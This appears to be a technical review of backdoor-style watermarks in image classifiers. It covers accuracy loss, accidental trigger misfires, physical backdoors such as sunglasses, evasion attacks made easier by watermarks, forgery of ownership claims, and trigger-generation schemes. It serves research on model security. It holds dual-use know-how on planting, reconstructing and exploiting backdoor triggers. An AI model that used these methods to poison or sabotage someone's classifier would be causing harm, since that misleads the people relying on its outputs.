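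Researchers also tolerate fairly large losses of accuracy when they study removal attacks. Lee and colleagues and Lukas and colleagues both count a stolen network as useful if it loses no more than five percentage points. That limit may be reasonable for a thief who wants a cheap copy, but for an owner with paying customers, a five-point loss would mean 500 more errors in every 10,000 pictures, not counting new errors that are offset by corrected ones.

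### Separating the watermark from retraining

Retraining with another seed would produce some of the 165 new errors even without a watermark. To find out how many, the owner can train several networks of each kind, for example five with the triggers and five without. All ten should use the same training pictures, augmentation and number of training steps, and only the seed should vary within each group. The owner then compares the labels that pairs of networks assign. The ten pairs of unmarked networks show how often labels change through retraining alone, and the 25 pairs of one marked and one unmarked network show how often they change when the watermark is added.

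In the example above, marked and unmarked networks disagreed on 3.6% of pictures. If pairs of unmarked networks disagree on 3.3%, the watermark adds 0.3 percentage points, or about 30 pictures in 10,000. If they disagree on 1%, the watermark accounts for most of the changes. Pairs that share a network aren't independent, so an ordinary test on the 35 pairs would overstate the certainty. A safer method is to reassign the names "marked" and "unmarked" among the ten networks in all 252 possible ways and count how many produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

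The owner can use the same ten networks to find individual pictures that the watermark harms. These are likely to be among the pictures that all five unmarked networks classify correctly and all five marked ones get wrong. If the watermark had no effect on a picture, each network would have the same probability $q$ of being right, and the chance of this pattern would be $q^5(1-q)^5$, which is at most one in 1,024. Among a thousand pictures with unstable labels, luck should produce about one such case at most. If the owner finds thirty, the watermark has almost certainly harmed most of them, and the owner can check what they have in common.

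Extra training is another possible confound. Adding two triggers to every batch increases the number of pictures a network processes, and marking a finished network means training it for longer. The unmarked group should therefore get the same amount of extra training on ordinary pictures. To separate the effect of the trigger pictures from that of their labels, another group could process the pictures without using the labels, for instance by passing them through the network only to update the batch statistics.

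Training several unmarked networks for comparison takes little time on small datasets. On a single older graphics processor, Lukas and colleagues needed about one hour to train an unmarked CIFAR-10 network and about 100 hours for ImageNet, so ten networks would take about 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. They had already assembled 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet to set the threshold for the ownership test. The 30 CIFAR-10 networks form 435 pairs, so they could have obtained the predictions needed to measure the effect of retraining.

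### Accuracy by class, confidence and unfamiliar data

Per-class accuracy, the share of correct answers for each class, such as birds or ships, shows which users are affected, while the disagreement rate shows only how many labels change. Suppose all 165 newly misclassified pictures in the example are birds that the marked network calls "airplane". If the test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, accuracy on birds falls from 93% to 76.5%, while overall accuracy still falls by only 0.30 points.

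Predictions of "airplane" become less reliable too. If 930 of the unmarked network's 1,000 "airplane" predictions were right, and the corrections involve only other classes, then 930 of the marked network's 1,165 are right, or about 80%. Owners who give every trigger the same label should first check what share of the predictions of that label are right.

Per-class results are imprecise because each class has few test pictures. The standard error is about 0.8 points for a CIFAR-10 class with 1,000 pictures and 93% accuracy, but 4.3 points for a CIFAR-100 class with 100 pictures and 75% accuracy. If two equally good networks made unrelated errors, the worst of the hundred classes would appear to lose about 15 points by chance. Real networks share many errors, so the figure should be lower, and researchers can measure how much lower by comparing the unmarked networks with each other.

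Calibration concerns the probabilities that a network attaches to its labels. A network is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort the test pictures into groups $B_1, \dots, B_m$ by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr|.$$

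A watermark can damage calibration without changing any predicted label. MEA-Defender, for example, can flatten the probabilities on genuine pictures. If a network assigns 60% confidence to every picture but classifies 93% of them correctly, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 33 percentage points. A clinic that used this network and sent every scan below 80% confidence to a doctor would have to send all its scans.

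Tests on shifted data use genuine inputs that differ systematically from the training pictures, such as photographs taken with another camera, in fog or at night. These tests are especially relevant to watermarks because shifted inputs fall where ordinary training pictures are scarce. With fewer of those pictures to hold the decision boundary in place, changes caused by the watermark are more likely to survive. For example, if noise triggers made the classifier less accurate on grainy night photographs, only a test on shifted data would show it.

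Qiu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of a network carrying their own watermark to see whether the triggers would still work. At a noise level of 0.05, accuracy on genuine inputs fell from 92.97% to 62.56%, and trigger accuracy fell from 100% to 15%. These figures are for the watermarked network alone. Noise also harms unmarked networks, so measuring the watermark's share of the 30-point loss would require testing unmarked networks on the same noisy images.

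All five comparisons discussed here use average accuracy to measure the effect of embedding a watermark, and Adi and colleagues also report top-five accuracy for ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues examined single classes and found that a watermark had ruined one class in a hundred. Researchers could also measure per-class accuracy, disagreement and calibration on the networks behind the published averages, since all three need only the predictions on the ordinary test set, but testing on shifted data would require new images.

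### What zero misfires in a test allows

To count misfires, an owner has to distinguish them from other errors. A reasonable sign of a misfire is that the marked networks repeatedly give a genuine picture a trigger's label, while the unmarked networks classify it correctly. Suppose the owner checks 10,000 genuine pictures this way and finds no misfires.

The true rate may still be above zero. If each input has probability $p$ of causing a misfire, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 inputs is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so the test rules out rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For a service that answers a million queries a day, that limit is about 300 misfires a day. A classifier that misfired 50 times a day at that volume would still produce none in the test about 60% of the time. If the owner had found one misfire, the limit would rise to about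 470 a day.

The upper limit on misfires is inversely proportional to the size of the test. With no misfires among 50,000 pictures, the limit is 60 a day. To show that a service has no more than one misfire in a million queries, the owner would need to test about three million genuine inputs without a misfire. The test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10,000 pictures each, so even a test with no misfires leaves considerable uncertainty about how many a busy service would have.

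The calculation also assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what users will send. Testing on clean, well-lit traffic signs, however many, puts no limit on the misfire rate for signs with stickers or graffiti. Misfires can also be unevenly spread among users. A fixed camera with a trigger-like pattern in view could cause thousands of misfires a day, while most other users never see one. An owner can learn more from a few hundred pictures chosen to resemble the triggers than from thousands more ordinary ones.

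## Genuine inputs that resemble a trigger, and attackers who imitate one

A network gives the assigned label to pictures that resemble a trigger as well as to the trigger itself. If the owner stamps "TEST" in one corner of car pictures, the network may learn to respond to that exact stamp, to any pale block of letters, or to any bright patch in that corner. Trigger accuracy is 100% in all three cases, but a network that responds to any bright patch will mislabel genuine pictures far more often.

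Qiu and colleagues compare a watermark to a lock that many keys can open. They call a pattern an approximate key if it differs from the trigger but still produces the watermark's response. A genuine photograph can contain such a pattern by accident, and an attacker can build one.

### Lookalikes in genuine pictures

Researchers have rarely counted how often genuine pictures set off a watermark. The most direct figures come from medical segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ or a growth by deciding whether each pixel belongs to it. In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that medical pictures often contain black borders, printed text and coloured patches, which are also popular triggers. They tested ordinary colonoscopy pictures, without an added trigger, using a detector that judges from a marked network's output whether the trigger is present. The table shows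 how often the detector wrongly reported a trigger for three network designs.

| Trigger | nnU-Net | Swin-UNet | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black border | 55.94% | 52.51% | 43.45% |
| Noise | 15.20% | 35.74% | 0.00% |
| Printed text | 23.81% | 27.91% | 0.0012% |
| Coloured patch | 14.93% | 15.79% | 0.0073% |

A black border is clearly a poor trigger for colonoscopy images. SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation network, almost never mistook anything for the text or the patch. The two smallest figures are probably misprints, though, because 0.0012% is one image in 83,000 and test sets of them usually have hundreds. If someone forgot to convert fractions to percentages, the true rates are 0.12% and 0.73%.

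Yu and colleagues give no figures for unmarked networks, so some of the reports may be detector errors. They also blame lookalikes for the damage that conventional backdoor watermarks do to segmentation, but lookalikes are probably only part of the explanation. They measure quality with the Dice score, which is 100 when the network's outline matches the doctor's exactly. A conventional watermark lowered SAM's score from 90.52 to 65.71 with a black border as the trigger, and to 82.40 with noise, even though no genuine picture had set off the noise trigger in SAM.

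These rates don't carry over directly to classifiers, because they depend on how often the pattern appears in the images a network receives. The small photographs in CIFAR-10 seldom have borders or captions. X-rays often have a printed "L" or "R" to mark the side of the body, so an X-ray classifier would have much the same problem with a text trigger.

### Everyday objects as triggers

Security research on backdoors offers more evidence about classifiers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They trained face-recognition networks to give one person's name to anyone wearing a chosen object. A quarter of the training pictures showed the object and were labelled with that name. For six of the seven objects, a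 VGG16 network gave that name to 98% to 100% of new photographs showing the object. For earrings, the rate was only 69%.

The network with the sunglasses trigger still had a clean accuracy of 100%, because nobody in the clean test photographs wore the sunglasses. Once deployed, it would misidentify almost every customer who wore them.

Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in digitally. Real sunglasses and bandanas then triggered the response about as often as the pasted ones. They mention an earlier network, trained with a digital yellow square as its trigger, that misread a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. An object on a real street can therefore trigger the same response as a stamp that the owner adds with image-editing software.

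Poor image quality gives little protection. The response to sunglasses and bandanas stayed strong under blur, compression and noise, even when these lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Not every lookalike will work, though. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that a physical trigger's effect depends on its placement, the viewpoint and the image quality.

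Many watermarks use far fewer triggers than this, but stamped pictures made up about half the training data of Namba and Sakuma's traffic-sign classifier. The sunglasses results are therefore a reasonable warning about that kind of watermark.

A network can also learn to respond to a much narrower range of inputs. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) describes a network that turns one picture into another and reveals a hidden mark when the input has a purple box in the top-left corner. Patches in other colours or positions did not reveal the mark, and the output's correlation with it was at most 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. But these were large changes to the trigger, and a slightly bluer box in the correct corner might still have revealed it.

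Owners can reduce the risk by avoiding patterns that are common in their data. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers by counting how often objects appear together. Jeans, for example, often appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. Mislabelling such photographs was enough to make an object already in them work as a trigger. An owner could use the same counts to reject a candidate trigger that appears in many genuine pictures. The counts cover only labelled objects, so the owner would have to check for similar logos and textures separately.

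### Measuring how narrowly a network responds

Qiu and colleagues measure specificity by adding Gaussian noise to a trigger until the watermark is about to stop responding. The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$, which starts at zero. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives the assigned label $y$. For $n$ triggers $x_i$, the program repeatedly updates

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_y(x_i+\epsilon) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x_i+\epsilon)\Big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

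where $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose the network gives the assigned label a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely label 0.05. The difference is 0.85, so the program increases the noise. When both probabilities are 0.45, the difference is zero and the noise stays where it is. The final $\sigma$ is the largest amount of noise the triggers tolerate on average. A small value means high specificity.

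The table gives this noise tolerance for the ten existing schemes that Qiu and colleagues tested.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled (EWE) | 0.386 | 0.328 | 0.623 |
| Added noise | 0.368 | 0.372 | 0.171 |
| Stamped word | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.133 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0.270 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Frontier stitching | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.137 |
| Exponential weighting | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
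| Margin-based | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.270 |
| Abstract pictures | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.064 |
| Faint pixel key | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.091 |
| Invisible stamp | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.623 |

Ordinary pictures in one marked CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise of 0.067 before their labels became uncertain. Pictures stamped with a word tolerated about five times as much. Abstract pictures with random labels tolerated about as much as ordinary pictures, which fits the earlier account of such triggers as isolated exceptions. The invisible stamp had one of the lowest tolerances on CIFAR-100 and almost the highest on TinyImageNet, so an owner can't rely on a scheme's result carrying over to a different network and dataset.

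Noise tolerance predicts misfires imperfectly because a genuine logo that resembles a trigger may be larger, tilted, or a few pixels to the left, and these differences aren't random noise. Suppose the trigger is a patch of random black and white pixels with values 0 and 1. Moving it by one pixel changes about half of the values, so the typical difference (the root mean square) is 0.71, about twice the largest CIFAR-10 tolerance in the table. The network may still respond to the moved patch, because most image classifiers apply the same pattern detectors at every position.

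### Cover images that carry near-copies

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose SEW (Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking), which trains the network to ignore patches that only resemble the trigger. They stamp a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels on 100 pictures and give all of them the same label. They then add 100 cover images, which carry noisy versions of the patch but keep their true labels. If the assigned label is "airplane", the network learns to classify a picture of a frog as "airplane" when it carries the exact patch, but as "frog" when the patch is slightly different.

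When the noise in the cover images had a standard deviation of 0.01, the images were so close to the triggers that the network learned only 53% of the triggers. At 1.00, they were so different that the network still tolerated noise of 0.213 on the real patch. The program therefore adjusts the noise every hundred training steps to match the amount that ordinary pictures currently tolerate. This adds about one second to each 73-second pass through the data.

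On CIFAR-10, the patch's noise tolerance fell from 0.3569 to 0.0364. Clean accuracy fell by 0.24 percentage points, from 93.03% with the same watermark without cover images to 92.79%. It fell by 0.17 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 points on TinyImageNet. Each of these losses in accuracy could be due to chance, although accuracy fell on all three datasets.

The patch has 36 pixels with three colour values each, or 108 values in total. Qiu and colleagues picture the possible near-copies as a ball in 108-dimensional space, with a radius proportional to the noise tolerance. Cutting the radius to about a tenth shrinks the volume by a factor of roughly $10^{107}$. Misfires won't fall by nearly as much, because almost all the excluded patterns are random specks that would never appear in a photograph.

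SEW's main purpose is to stop thieves from removing the watermark. Several removal attacks reconstruct a near-copy of the trigger and then train the network to ignore it. After one such attack, Dehydra, trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.67% without cover images and 98.67% with them.

The drawback is that slight noise also disables most true triggers, as the noise test in the previous section showed. A thief could add such noise to every query, but accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall so far that few customers would pay for the service. Milder processing may worry the owner more. A suspect's service may resize or compress every picture it receives, which could distort a 36-pixel patch much more than the picture around it.

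Cover images could also address accidental lookalikes more directly than random noise does, by including patterns the network is likely to encounter on the road. An owner who stamps "TEST" on traffic signs could add correctly labelled signs with other words, other fonts and real stickers, so the network would learn to ignore those markings.

### Errors that an attacker forces

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to make a classifier mislabel it, for instance to get a banned picture past a content filter. Zhu and colleagues tested whether watermarks make these attacks easier, using Imagenette, the collection of larger photographs in ten classes. They compared unmarked networks with networks watermarked in four different ways. One of these methods, randomised smoothing, embeds the watermark so that it survives small changes to the weights.

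In one test, the attacker had to find a single pattern that changes no more than 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, and causes errors in as many pictures as possible. In another, the attacker could choose different changes for each picture but was limited to 50 pixels, less than 0.1%. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Network | Clean accuracy | One pattern for all pictures | Separate changes for each picture |
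|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.32% | 2.44% | 32.36% |
| Entangled (EWE) | 95.92% | 83.20% | 84.76% |
| Randomised smoothing | 97.24% | 71.04% | 72.48% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.92% | 67.08% | 80.08% |
| Margin-based | 89.80% | 12.28% | 38.88% |

The network with randomised smoothing lost only about one percentage point of clean accuracy, but the single pattern succeeded 29 times as often on it as on unmarked networks. An ordinary accuracy test barely shows this damage because ordinary pictures rarely fall in the regions that the attacker looks for.

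The margin-based network resisted the single pattern best among the watermarked networks. It already misclassifies 10.2% of unaltered pictures, so if the success rate counts every wrong answer, the pattern added only about two points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the scheme's adversarial training on the triggers, which makes the network more robust in general. They warn that the watermark still isn't harmless, because a common pattern they recovered from its randomly mislabelled triggers caused far more errors in new pictures than Gaussian noise did.

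Keeping the trigger secret doesn't prevent these attacks, because any pattern that produces the watermark's response will work. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate which small changes to a picture bring it closer to a wrong label. In a watermarked network, these calculations tend to find such patterns, because the network has learned to give the trigger's label after unusually small changes.

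The wrong answers support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues attacked the entangled network without targeting a particular class, many of the altered pictures were given the watermark's assigned labels. When they tried to move pictures from the watermark's source class to its assigned class, they succeeded 80.80% of the time with entangled watermarks and 75.20% with randomised smoothing, compared with 8.40% on unmarked networks. MEA-Defender has no fixed stamp to reconstruct, since each of its triggers combines two photographs, but it was still far more vulnerable than an unmarked network.

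Other researchers had found the same weakness in backdoored classifiers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found replacement triggers that worked as well as the original or better, using the finished network and some human judgement but not the original trigger or training data. The same method did not break classifiers without a backdoor. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MOVE*, used a watermarked network to reconstruct a pattern that closely resembled the real trigger, and they consider this a security risk added by the watermark.

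### How much a watermark adds to the risk

Such attacks are less of a worry for a private service than for a published model, whose weights anyone can download. Calculating the changes directly requires the weights, and a company that sells only predictions keeps them to itself. But a customer can extract a copy of the private model and prepare the attack on the copy, as Zhu and colleagues did with a network watermarked using MEA-Defender. Patterns calculated on an extracted copy fooled the original network 47.88% of the time, compared with 15.88% for patterns calculated on an unrelated, unmarked network. A watermark that survives copying therefore also helps the attacker, because the copy inherits some of the original's weaknesses.

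Adversarial training on the ordinary pictures reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to the margin-based network and an unmarked one, the watermarked network remained easier to fool throughout training. Fine-tuning a finished network on adversarial examples can also damage its watermark. In their tests, it reduced trigger accuracy to 25% for the margin-based watermark and 32% for MEA-Defender. An owner who wants both a watermark and resistance to adversarial examples would probably have to train for them together.

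Attackers can fool unmarked networks too. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 networks that nobody had deliberately tampered with. They found 315 patterns that worked like backdoors, with at least one in every network. One ImageNet classifier assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single wrong class when a patch covered 0.9% of each picture. Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data.

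The 2.44% success rate on unmarked networks applies to one search method, one dataset and a limit of 200 pixels, so it doesn't show that they are safe. The patch that Tao and colleagues found was about twice that size. A watermark mainly makes an existing kind of attack easier. The effect is greatest for a single reusable pattern, which succeeded about 30 times as often on three of the four watermarked networks as on unmarked ones. When each picture was changed separately, those three were only two to three times as vulnerable as unmarked networks. The reusable pattern is the more practical threat, because an attacker can calculate it once, share it and apply it to any number of pictures.

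An attacker who can edit the digital file before the classifier receives it can use either method. Attacking through a camera is harder, because scattered changes to single pixels are unlikely to survive printing and photographing. Stamped watermarks are more vulnerable to camera attacks than watermarks that use mislabelled photographs or noise images, because a printed sticker can imitate a stamp.

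Higher specificity may make errors harder to force as well as less likely to happen by accident. Qiu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, a program that reconstructs possible triggers from a network, and the patterns it recovered from SEW networks looked almost the same as those from unmarked ones. This suggests that the cover images had removed the shortcut to the assigned label. But their tests measured whether the watermark survived removal, not how often an attacker could force an error. A network that doesn't respond to noisy copies of a patch may still respond to a pattern that an attacker has calculated. Running Zhu and colleagues' two tests on a SEW network would show whether it does.

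## Generating triggers and training data instead of storing real images

To embed a watermark, an owner needs a few trigger images and many more ordinary images, which keep the classifier accurate while it learns the triggers. The owner can generate both kinds. Generating the triggers affects which genuine inputs might set off the watermark by mistake. Replacing the ordinary images with surrogate data (generated or unrelated images that stand in for missing training data) affects how many new errors the classifier makes on all other inputs.

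### Triggers from a hash chain

The owner can keep a secret key and compute the triggers from it, instead of storing a set of pictures that can leak or run out. Owners usually do this with a hash function, which turns any data into a code of fixed length. The code is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and changing one bit of the data changes the code unpredictably.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack*, build a chain of triggers in this way. The owner picks a starting picture $X_1$ and a key $k$. For a classifier with $N$ classes, two public hash functions then determine every later picture and every label:

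$$X_l = H_X(X_{l-1}, k), \qquad y_l = H_y(X_l) \bmod N.$$

To make the next picture, the program cuts the current one into blocks of 32 pixel values, appends the key to each block and hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Each 256-bit output supplies exactly 32 new pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so each step hashes 96 blocks. For the label, the program hashes the whole picture, divides the resulting number by $N$ and keeps the remainder. With ten classes, the remainder is the number's last decimal digit.

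The chain is meant to stop people from inventing trigger sets for networks they don't own. A forger can choose any first image, even an adversarial example, but the hash functions determine all the others. On CIFAR-10, forged chains matched an average of 3.4 labels out of 38, and the ownership test requires 36.

Every picture in the hash chain after the first looks like random noise, which makes misfires very unlikely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise picture differs from a plain grey photograph by about 0.29 per value (root mean square), and from any other photograph by more. The abstract triggers that Qiu and colleagues tested stopped working at noise levels of 0.04 to 0.07. If hash-chain triggers respond about as narrowly, no ordinary photograph is similar enough to set one off. The first picture is also a trigger, so an owner who starts the chain with a real photograph will probably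 teach the network one mislabelled genuine picture.

A plain background in the starting picture causes another problem, because identical blocks produce identical hashes and the background becomes a repeating tile in every later picture. A network can learn repeated tiles as a general pattern more easily than true noise, and a thief can spot them more easily. Starting from random noise avoids both problems.

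The owner can't choose the labels directly, which matters if some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. The owner can still try several keys to avoid a dangerous label. With 43 traffic-sign classes and 25 triggers, more than half of all keys assign no trigger to a given class.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two triggers in every batch of 100 pictures. Clean accuracy fell from 90.88% to 90.57% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 72.73% to 73.34% on CIFAR-100. Their comparison with other schemes gives slightly different changes, a loss of 0.51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and a gain of 0.66 on CIFAR-100. Retraining alone could produce changes of about this size. Increasing the number of triggers to 400 did not visibly reduce accuracy.

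### Revealing a few triggers at a time

In a dispute, the owner of such a chain gives the authority the starting picture and the key, from which anyone can compute all the triggers. If the picture and key leak, the whole set is useless. Choi and colleagues solve this by revealing triggers in the reverse of the order they were computed. They compute the last trigger from the key and each earlier trigger by hashing the one after it. The owner reveals trigger 1 in the first dispute and trigger 2 in the next. Anyone can then check that trigger 2 hashes to trigger 1, but nobody else could have computed trigger 2 in advance.

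The trigger labels come from the owner's digital signature, and the suggested signature is a hash of the owner's name. This makes the threshold of 14 matches out of 100 look even riskier. An unmarked network reaches that threshold by luck about one time in eight, so if the judge accepts any spelling of a company's name, a false claimant needs to try only about eight spellings.

Li and Wang also use a backward chain, in which each code depends on the next two. They calculate that an owner with $N$ triggers who shows $K$ at a time can survive at least $N-K$ leaks, because each new dispute needs only one new trigger. One new trigger is enough to expose someone who only repeats leaked evidence. But a thief may retrain the copy to answer every leaked trigger differently, and then only unseen triggers still work as evidence. In that case, an owner with 50 triggers who shows 20 at a time has only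 two fresh sets, although Li and Wang's formula gives at least 30 survivable leaks.

Generated triggers also tend to look alike. A thief who knows the public recipe can make similar pictures, train a copy of the network to put them all in one class, and use that copy to block suspicious queries. Blocking one of $C$ equally common classes lowers the service's accuracy by at most $1/C$. In Li and Wang's tests, this attack often reduced trigger accuracy to about chance. They resist it by adjusting each trigger's pixels until a network fine-tuned on ordinary-looking pictures still gives the trigger its assigned label.

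The adjusted triggers generally reduce clean accuracy less, because the network has to change less to give their labels, but they have two likely drawbacks. First, the adjustment makes the network process the triggers more like ordinary pictures, so they lose some of the distance from genuine inputs that makes noise safe. Second, the judge must accept pictures that differ slightly from what the recipe produces. A false claimant could use that tolerance to turn the pictures from an invented chain into adversarial examples for a stranger's network.

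### Real pictures with hashed labels

*ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) uses hashing only for the labels. Its triggers are 40, 64 or 128 unaltered training pictures. It hashes all the triggers together with the owner's key and derives every label from the result. If each picture were hashed separately, a false claimant could make an adversarial example that the network calls "ship" and then keep flipping the lowest bit of a random pixel until the hash also gave "ship". With ten classes, this would take ten attempts on average for each picture. When the pictures are hashed together, changing one bit in one picture changes the whole list of labels, so the claimant has to keep trying until enough labels match the network's predictions at once.

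Kallas and Furon measure the strength of the evidence by its rarity in bits, $R = -\log_2 \Pr(M \ge m)$, where $M$ is the number of matches under a random key and $m$ is the number the owner obtained. Their MNIST network learned 33 of 40 triggers, which gives a rarity of 86 bits. A false claimant would need to try about $2^{86}$ random keys to get as many matches.

Clean accuracy on MNIST fell by 0.05 percentage points with 40 triggers, 0.18 with 64 and 0.24 with 128. The largest loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.66 points, or 0.9 points for a network trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10. The MNIST losses are close to the share of training pictures with wrong labels, which is 0.27% for 128 triggers. The 0.66-point loss on CIFAR-10 is about four times the share of wrongly labeled pictures, though chance could explain much of a difference that size on 10,000 test pictures.

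ROSE gives strong protection against forgery but none of the benefits of generated triggers. The owner has to store the real pictures exactly, since re-saving one as a JPEG would change all the labels, and the judge still sees the pictures. Each mislabelled photograph also still lies among genuine inputs of its true class.

### A digital signature as the trigger

A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) connects a signature checker to the classifier. If an input comes with a valid signature, the checker replaces the classifier's answer with another label. Otherwise, the user gets the classifier's normal answer.

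The owner can hide the signature invisibly in the lowest bits of the pixel values. Signing any picture turns it into a trigger, so the owner doesn't need a fixed trigger set. Ngo and colleagues did use a fixed set to test their watermark. It consisted of 100 MNIST digits, each with its own signature and a label computed from the key and the picture. With valid signatures, all 100 answers matched the assigned labels. Without them, 14% matched on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.

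A genuine photograph is practically impossible to mistake for a trigger, because it would have to contain a valid signature by chance. If that happened at any noticeable rate, a forger could succeed by submitting random pictures. The classifier has no triggers to learn, so its weights don't change, and its accuracy stayed at 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet.

Because the checker is separate from the classifier, a thief who has the program can delete the checker and keep the classifier. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, assuming the thief leaves the checker in place. They acknowledge that the watermark does not protect against model extraction, and suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate. A service that resizes or compresses uploads would also destroy the hidden signatures.

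The secret key also becomes a serious risk. Ngo and colleagues show that its holder can force errors on almost any picture. Accuracy on signed pictures fell to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and 1.03% on ImageNet. An attacker can imitate a learned stamp, but nobody can force these errors without the key. If the key leaks, whoever obtains it can make the classifier fail at will, using altered pictures that look normal.

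### Anchors that hold the decision boundary in place

A company that buys a classifier may not receive the training images. It can still use hash-chain triggers, but Li and Wang found that training on the triggers alone ruins the network. Their solution is based on data-free distillation, a method for copying a network without its training data.

The method uses three networks. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, the owner's network $M$ scores each picture for every class, and a new "student" network $S$ tries to give the same scores. The student trains to reduce the disagreement, while the generator trains to increase it. For a generator $G$ and random inputs $z$, the disagreement is

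$$D(G,S) = \sum_{z} \big(M(G(z)) - S(G(z))\big)^2.$$

Once the student has copied one part of the decision boundary, the generator can increase the disagreement only by moving to another part, so over time its pictures should cover much of the boundary. They don't have to look like anything a person would recognise. Li and Wang call these pictures anchors and use them in place of training data.

To embed the watermark, they start from the finished network and minimise

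$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{M}(t_n), l_n\big) + \lambda \sum_{s=1}^{10N} \big\|\hat{M}(G(z_s)) - M(G(z_s))\big\|_1 .$$

The first sum is the usual classification loss for the triggers $t_n$ and their labels $l_n$. The second adds up the differences between the scores of the marked network $\hat{M}$ and those of the original on the anchors, with $\lambda = 5$. If a trigger moves the boundary past an anchor, the second sum grows and training moves the boundary back.

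The anchor term is stricter than a requirement to preserve accuracy, because it penalises any departure from the original network's scores, even where the original was wrong. Ordinary training allows any change that keeps the average loss low. The anchor term therefore limits the disagreement rate directly, but only on generated pictures. Across twenty repetitions of each experiment, anchors preserved accuracy best on all four datasets.

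### Stopping the generator early

Training the generator can take longer than training the original classifier, but Yan and colleagues found that most of this time is unnecessary for watermarking. A student network trained from scratch needs difficult pictures to copy the finer parts of the original's decision boundary, but a marked network starts as an exact copy of the original, so the easier pictures that the generator produces early on are enough to keep its boundary close to the original's.

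The disagreement between the networks falls quickly at first, then slowly. Yan and colleagues measure how sharply this disagreement curve bends and record the largest value from an initial period of training. They stop when the bend falls to a tenth of that value. The table shows the results with 100 pure-noise triggers and 1,000 generated pictures. All the marked networks learned every trigger.

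| Dataset and network | Original accuracy | Marked, full training | Marked, stopped early | Generator time, full | Generator time, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.34% | 95.26% | 95.23% | 3 h 39 min | 51 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 95.13% | 95.20% | 95.15% | 6 h 17 min | 2 h 14 min |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.91% | 77.32% | 77.28% | 3 h 35 min | 1 h 0 min |
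| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 78.16% | 78.14% | 78.14% | 6 h 21 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Caltech101, ResNet-18 | 79.06% | 78.88% | 78.64% | 1 h 25 min | 28 min |
| Caltech101, ResNet-34 | 78.23% | 77.94% | 77.29% | 1 h 52 min | 44 min |

Stopping early saved 61% to 77% of the time. The watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, about as much as many schemes that use the real training data. The largest loss, 0.94 points, was on Caltech101, and most of it came from stopping early.

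Yan and colleagues also tried pure noise as surrogate data. It protected accuracy better than using no surrogate data, but generated images worked clearly better on the larger photographs of Caltech101. They suggest this is because noise can cover the possible inputs fairly well when images are small.

Someone who steals a network without its training data can use the same method to embed a second watermark with little loss of accuracy, then claim to be the owner. Yan and colleagues recommend that designers treat such overwriting as a standard attack. Time-stamped commitments help, since the true owner's commitment is older.

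### Cutting surrogate data from one photograph

In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) make training data from one detailed photograph, such as a busy Japanese street, without training a generator. They cut the photograph into thousands of patches, which they also rotate, skew and recolour, and label the patches with the original network's outputs. They stamp a pattern on 10% of the patches and give those a single target label. The owner needs to keep only the photograph secret.

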